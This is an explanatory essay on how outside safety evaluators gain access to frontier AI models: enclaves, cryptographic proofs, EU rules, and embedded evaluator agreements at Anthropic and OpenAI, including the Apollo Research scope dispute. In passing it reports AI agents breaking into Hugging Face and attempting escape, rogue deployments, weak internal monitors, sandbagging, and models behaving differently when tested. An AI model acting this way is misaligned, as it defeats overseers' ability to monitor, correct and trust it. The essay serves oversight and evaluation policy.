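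With an enclave, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer's account of which program ran, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and confirm that the developer supplied the same weights it gives to customers. The developer still faces risks from mistakes in the program and from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks as a theft risk for any access to the machines that run a model.

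Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended research, because both sides have to inspect the program again whenever the evaluator changes it. A very large model also needs dozens of protected chips with encrypted connections between them. Charnock and colleagues add that existing enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They think enclaves must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

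### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a fact about its model without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment *C*, such as a hash of the weights *w*, so that it can't quietly switch to another model later. The evaluator sends a prompt *x*. The developer runs the model, returns the answer *y* and attaches a proof of the statement

$$\text{there is a } w \text{ with } \operatorname{hash}(w)=C \text{ and } f_w(x)=y$$

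where *f* is the calculation the model performs. The evaluator's computer can check the proof without learning *w*. If the developer also supplies proofs with its answers to customers, the evaluator can confirm that customers get the model that passed the test. Similar proofs could cover other calculations, such as a probe's score or a count of benchmark questions in the training data.

A proof shows only that the developer did the stated calculation correctly. The evaluator still has to judge whether the test was a good one and whether the dataset behind a commitment is the one the developer trained on. The developer also sees the prompt unless the two sides add another protection.

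The main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token performs about 100 trillion multiplications and additions to write 1,000 tokens. The proof has to cover all of them, and proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. Proof systems also usually work with whole numbers, so the developer may have to prove results for a rounded version of the model. Charnock and colleagues consider both these proofs and enclaves too inefficient for reliable use at frontier scale.

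### Can the risks be mitigated?

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage the security and staffing problems with existing technology and precautions from other industries. The argument is strongest for grey-box access. OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning and token probabilities to ordinary customers, so offering them to a few vetted evaluators adds little risk. Evaluators who need unfiltered fine-tuning could create a dangerous model, but it would stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use and delete it afterwards.

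The comparison with other industries is weaker for white-box access. A bank inspector who leaks customer records does serious harm but doesn't enable anyone to copy the bank, whereas someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy of the product. Developers therefore have reason to demand a much lower chance of failure than banks accept from their inspectors. Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often invite outside assessors, and infer that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the risks. Those invitations show that companies find the access they already grant worthwhile, but they are weak evidence that granting more would be.

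Security controls can also exclude some evaluators. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access, along with hardware keys, staff training and rules for reporting breaches. A government institute can probably meet these requirements, but a three-person university group may not be able to, even if it has the best method for the question.

A developer's researchers already work with the model's weights. If 300 employees have access, five outside evaluators using a restricted interface add few new opportunities for theft, and fewer still if their accounts expire after a month. A developer that refuses such limited access on security grounds should be able to explain why the evaluators are so much riskier than its staff.

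White-box interfaces therefore look feasible, but nobody has yet shown that one is secure for a frontier model. A developer could test this by giving evaluators such an interface to an older model while paying a separate team to try to extract the weights through it.

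## How much access do outside safety evaluators get?

Before 2026, an outside evaluator usually got API access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release and had a few days to prompt it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, evaluators had about a week. The auditors in the sandbagging game ran out of time even though they had longer than that.

Some evaluators also worked with earlier versions. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. METR, one of those testers, was concerned that it had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models such as o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have brought out better performance, so its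 scores were closer to a minimum than to a measure of what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Evaluators got more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular model release. It examined whether AI agents working inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Opportunity depends on a company's safeguards as much as on its model, so METR also used information from the companies and the results of an exercise in which a red-teamer had worked inside one of them.

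### What European rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most capable models, compared with five in a one-week test. The AI Act describes these models as posing systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs agrees to have qualified outsiders test each such model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

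Under the Code, evaluators should also have "appropriate" access, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make the word more definite. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels correspond to the Code's different standards of access, though they expect the standards may change.

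Evaluators can use the levels to briefly tell readers what access and information they had. But each higher level includes both more access to the model and more information about it, so someone who reads a company's internal test results but can only send prompts to its model fits none of the three. Several of the evaluators who moved into AI companies in late 2026 are in roughly that position.

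The European Commission can demand access without a company's agreement. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

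The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Outside evaluators can get access under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints them. A university group or a non-profit can't use it to get access for its own research, so most evaluators still depend on the access companies agree to give them.

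### Why evaluators want to be inside the company

Even a long test of the final model comes too late to deal with some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use new models internally long before releasing them. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs and what staff do when they see something worrying. An evaluator with access only to the model can't check these procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour may not continue in ordinary work.

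Apollo Research's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The problem arose in development long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

In the investigation that followed, METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' transcripts and messages but couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't rerun the situation to count how often the model tried to escape. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened in July but much weaker evidence of how likely it was to happen again. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

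An outside evaluator working at OpenAI before July might have seen early warning signs, but this is a guess. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outside evaluator would have had, and they didn't prevent the incident. Outside evaluators are most useful when they look for things that staff have missed or have reasons to overlook.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam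 Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access that would let evaluators observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

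Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes part of it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could arguably fulfill it by hiring an outside group to test a finished model through an API.

On 22 September, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In a second document that day, OpenAI said it wants assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific statements that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). For instance, a company might claim that its monitors read every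 action its agents take during internal use. A safety case combines several such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the risk that remains.

OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. It proposes grey-box access for testing safeguards against jailbreaks. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

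Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also favours organising the work around safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Influence is the hardest of these to write into an agreement, because a company can give evaluators access to every file and still ignore a critical report.

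### The terms in force

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and other organisations.

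OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Goodfire and METR in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table shows the agreements as the organisations announced them. Apollo Research has since disputed how OpenAI is applying their agreement.

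| Evaluator | Scope | Timing | What it can examine | What it can publish | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Since October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the access of Anthropic's risk team | Its conclusions, with no veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Anthropic decides on redactions; METR can disclose that it made them |
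| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI's dispute process |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Agreed in November 2026 | Model internals | Findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI's dispute process |
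| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of monitoring | Agreed in November 2026 | Checkpoints to sample from, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | Reports under OpenAI's publication rules | OpenAI's dispute process |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | A report without results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives, then a board committee |

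Only Goodfire's assignment centres on activations and other model internals. The other three teams at OpenAI mostly get outside-the-box access, such as training records, internal tests and staff, which suits their questions. To judge whether OpenAI's tests would catch a deceptive model, Transluce needs to read those tests and see what past models did in them. A copy of the weights would be much less useful. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, which count the raw chain of thought as black-box output, Transluce has close to AL1 access to the model itself, but it gets considerably more information than AL1 provides.

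Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The work could be valuable either way, because the interpretability skills it requires are still scarce outside the large companies. But the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outside readers.

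METR's assignment at OpenAI is limited to one selected reinforcement learning run, but METR has unusual freedom within it. It can set its own priorities, sample from the relevant checkpoints, and design further experiments based on what it finds. But it can't conclude from the results that OpenAI's other training runs were free of the same problem.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can use some of its own tests and tools, and it can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to share the transcripts behind an internal deception test, for example, readers would know about the refusal and could give Transluce's verdict on that test less weight. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader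 assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

### Talking to employees

Employees know things that aren't in any file, such as which tests their colleagues distrust or which alarms they ignore. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

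Apollo Research can speak freely only to OpenAI employees the company has approved. It has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rule may protect trade secrets, but it could also discourage an employee who wants to report a problem without a manager finding out.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during a training run. If Apollo Research finds a two-week gap in the monitor's logs, it can report this under the usual rules on confidential information. Without access to the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal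 and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

It is reasonable to check employees' statements, because an employee may be mistaken or have heard the story second-hand. But if those statements must be checked, access to staff is much more useful when an evaluator can also search the company's records.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. The first report under the agreement shows how much that right covers.

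METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

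METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers can't tell from METR's conclusions whether another expert would have interpreted the evidence differently.

An earlier review by METR was easier for readers to assess because they could compare it with the published argument it criticized. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's staff did not yet have employee-like access, so the review shows that outsiders can find serious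 weaknesses in a safety argument without such access.

Access is therefore only part of what makes an assessment convincing. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. Few people can repeat an experiment on a confidential model, but a second team with the same access could analyse the same transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions. If both teams reached the same answer, the public would have more reason to trust it, even with the transcripts redacted.

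OpenAI will let Transluce test at least one internal-only model, but Transluce can't publish any results about such models. This leaves another gap, because companies' internal use of unreleased models was one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company, but the public will have to rely on that committee to act on them.

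### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

Apollo Research planned to spend four months assessing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests couldn't provoke subversion, that models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". It also promised access to training data, records of changes made during training, flagged behaviour and researchers who could explain it.

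In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and expressed disappointment at what Chen saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

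Chen's reply used the word "initial", so OpenAI may add more access later. OpenAI's November announcement also said "selected", which gives the company a good deal of discretion. But the announcement referred to more than one model, and to evidence from internal use as well as training. If Meinke's description is accurate, the access is narrower than an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected.

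The scope of assessors' access limits which safety claims they can support. Suppose a model's training has eight stages, one of which rewards deception, and the assessors can examine only one stage chosen at random. They have a seven in eight chance of finding nothing, even if they never miss a problem in the stage they examine. A clean result would therefore barely support the claim that training was safe, although finding a bad reward would disprove it. Training data from one stage also can't show what models did during internal use. For that, assessors need records of how employees and agents used the models.

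Nightingale reached a similar conclusion. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little for Apollo Research to assess the claims it was supposed to. Nightingale had already criticised the programme in November, so it was not a neutral judge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that, before the dispute, Apollo Research had said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

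The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can use outside organisations instead. That argument is weaker if OpenAI can decide after signing an agreement how much those organisations will see. But the disagreement is public partly because OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could explain the limits of its work. An evaluator with a stricter confidentiality agreement might not have been able to disclose the narrower scope.

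### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An AI company can let an evaluator's agreement expire after a critical report, an option a bank doesn't have with its regulator. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

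METR's May review is some evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic despite these ties. But METR could only publish its disagreement and had no authority over what Anthropic did about it. Public criticism can still affect a company through employees, customers and lawmakers. NPR reports that METR's November findings about Anthropic led to calls for new regulation.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. An evaluator that gets most of its income from the company it assesses has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody there asks for a favourable report. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy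 AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology it will be evaluating. Anthropic includes in its criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them.

Goodfire's position is less clear. The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also sells interpretability services and has reasons to keep a large customer satisfied. OpenAI's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. These rules can reduce obvious conflicts, such as an evaluator negotiating for a job at OpenAI during an assessment.

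OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before they work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who reads its confidential files, but it could use this power to exclude critics. Publishing the number of people rejected, with a general reason for each, would make such exclusions harder to hide.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, the final appeal is to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can overrule the staff whose work is under review, and Transluce describes it as independent. But it belongs to the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so it isn't independent in the way a court or regulator would be.

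### Researchers without an agreement

These arrangements cover a few organisations. A graduate student who wants to test Claude Fable 5.2 for the same kinds of behaviour has to buy the same restricted access as any other customer.

Independent researchers also risk losing the access they have. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, and the request may look just like a real attacker's. The company's automated systems may then suspend the account. The researcher could also face a legal claim for breaking the terms of service or, in some cases, an anti-hacking law. These risks may discourage researchers from testing a product or reporting what they find.

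In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could let a trusted university or non-profit decide who qualifies, so that the company couldn't quietly exclude its critics, or it could give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

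The difficult part is telling good-faith researchers from attackers. An attacker could claim to be doing research, and a company can't overlook a request for help with a weapon just because it comes from a university address. Advance registration would help because the company could compare what researchers do with the plans they submitted. Researchers might still need supervised accounts for the most dangerous subjects.

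A safe harbour could protect thousands of people at little cost, including people who test languages, professions and situations that a six-person team inside a company would not think of. It would not give them deeper access, so an embedded team is better placed to examine a training run or check whether a monitor was switched on. Neither arrangement can replace the other, so a company that hosts evaluators still has good reason to protect outside researchers.
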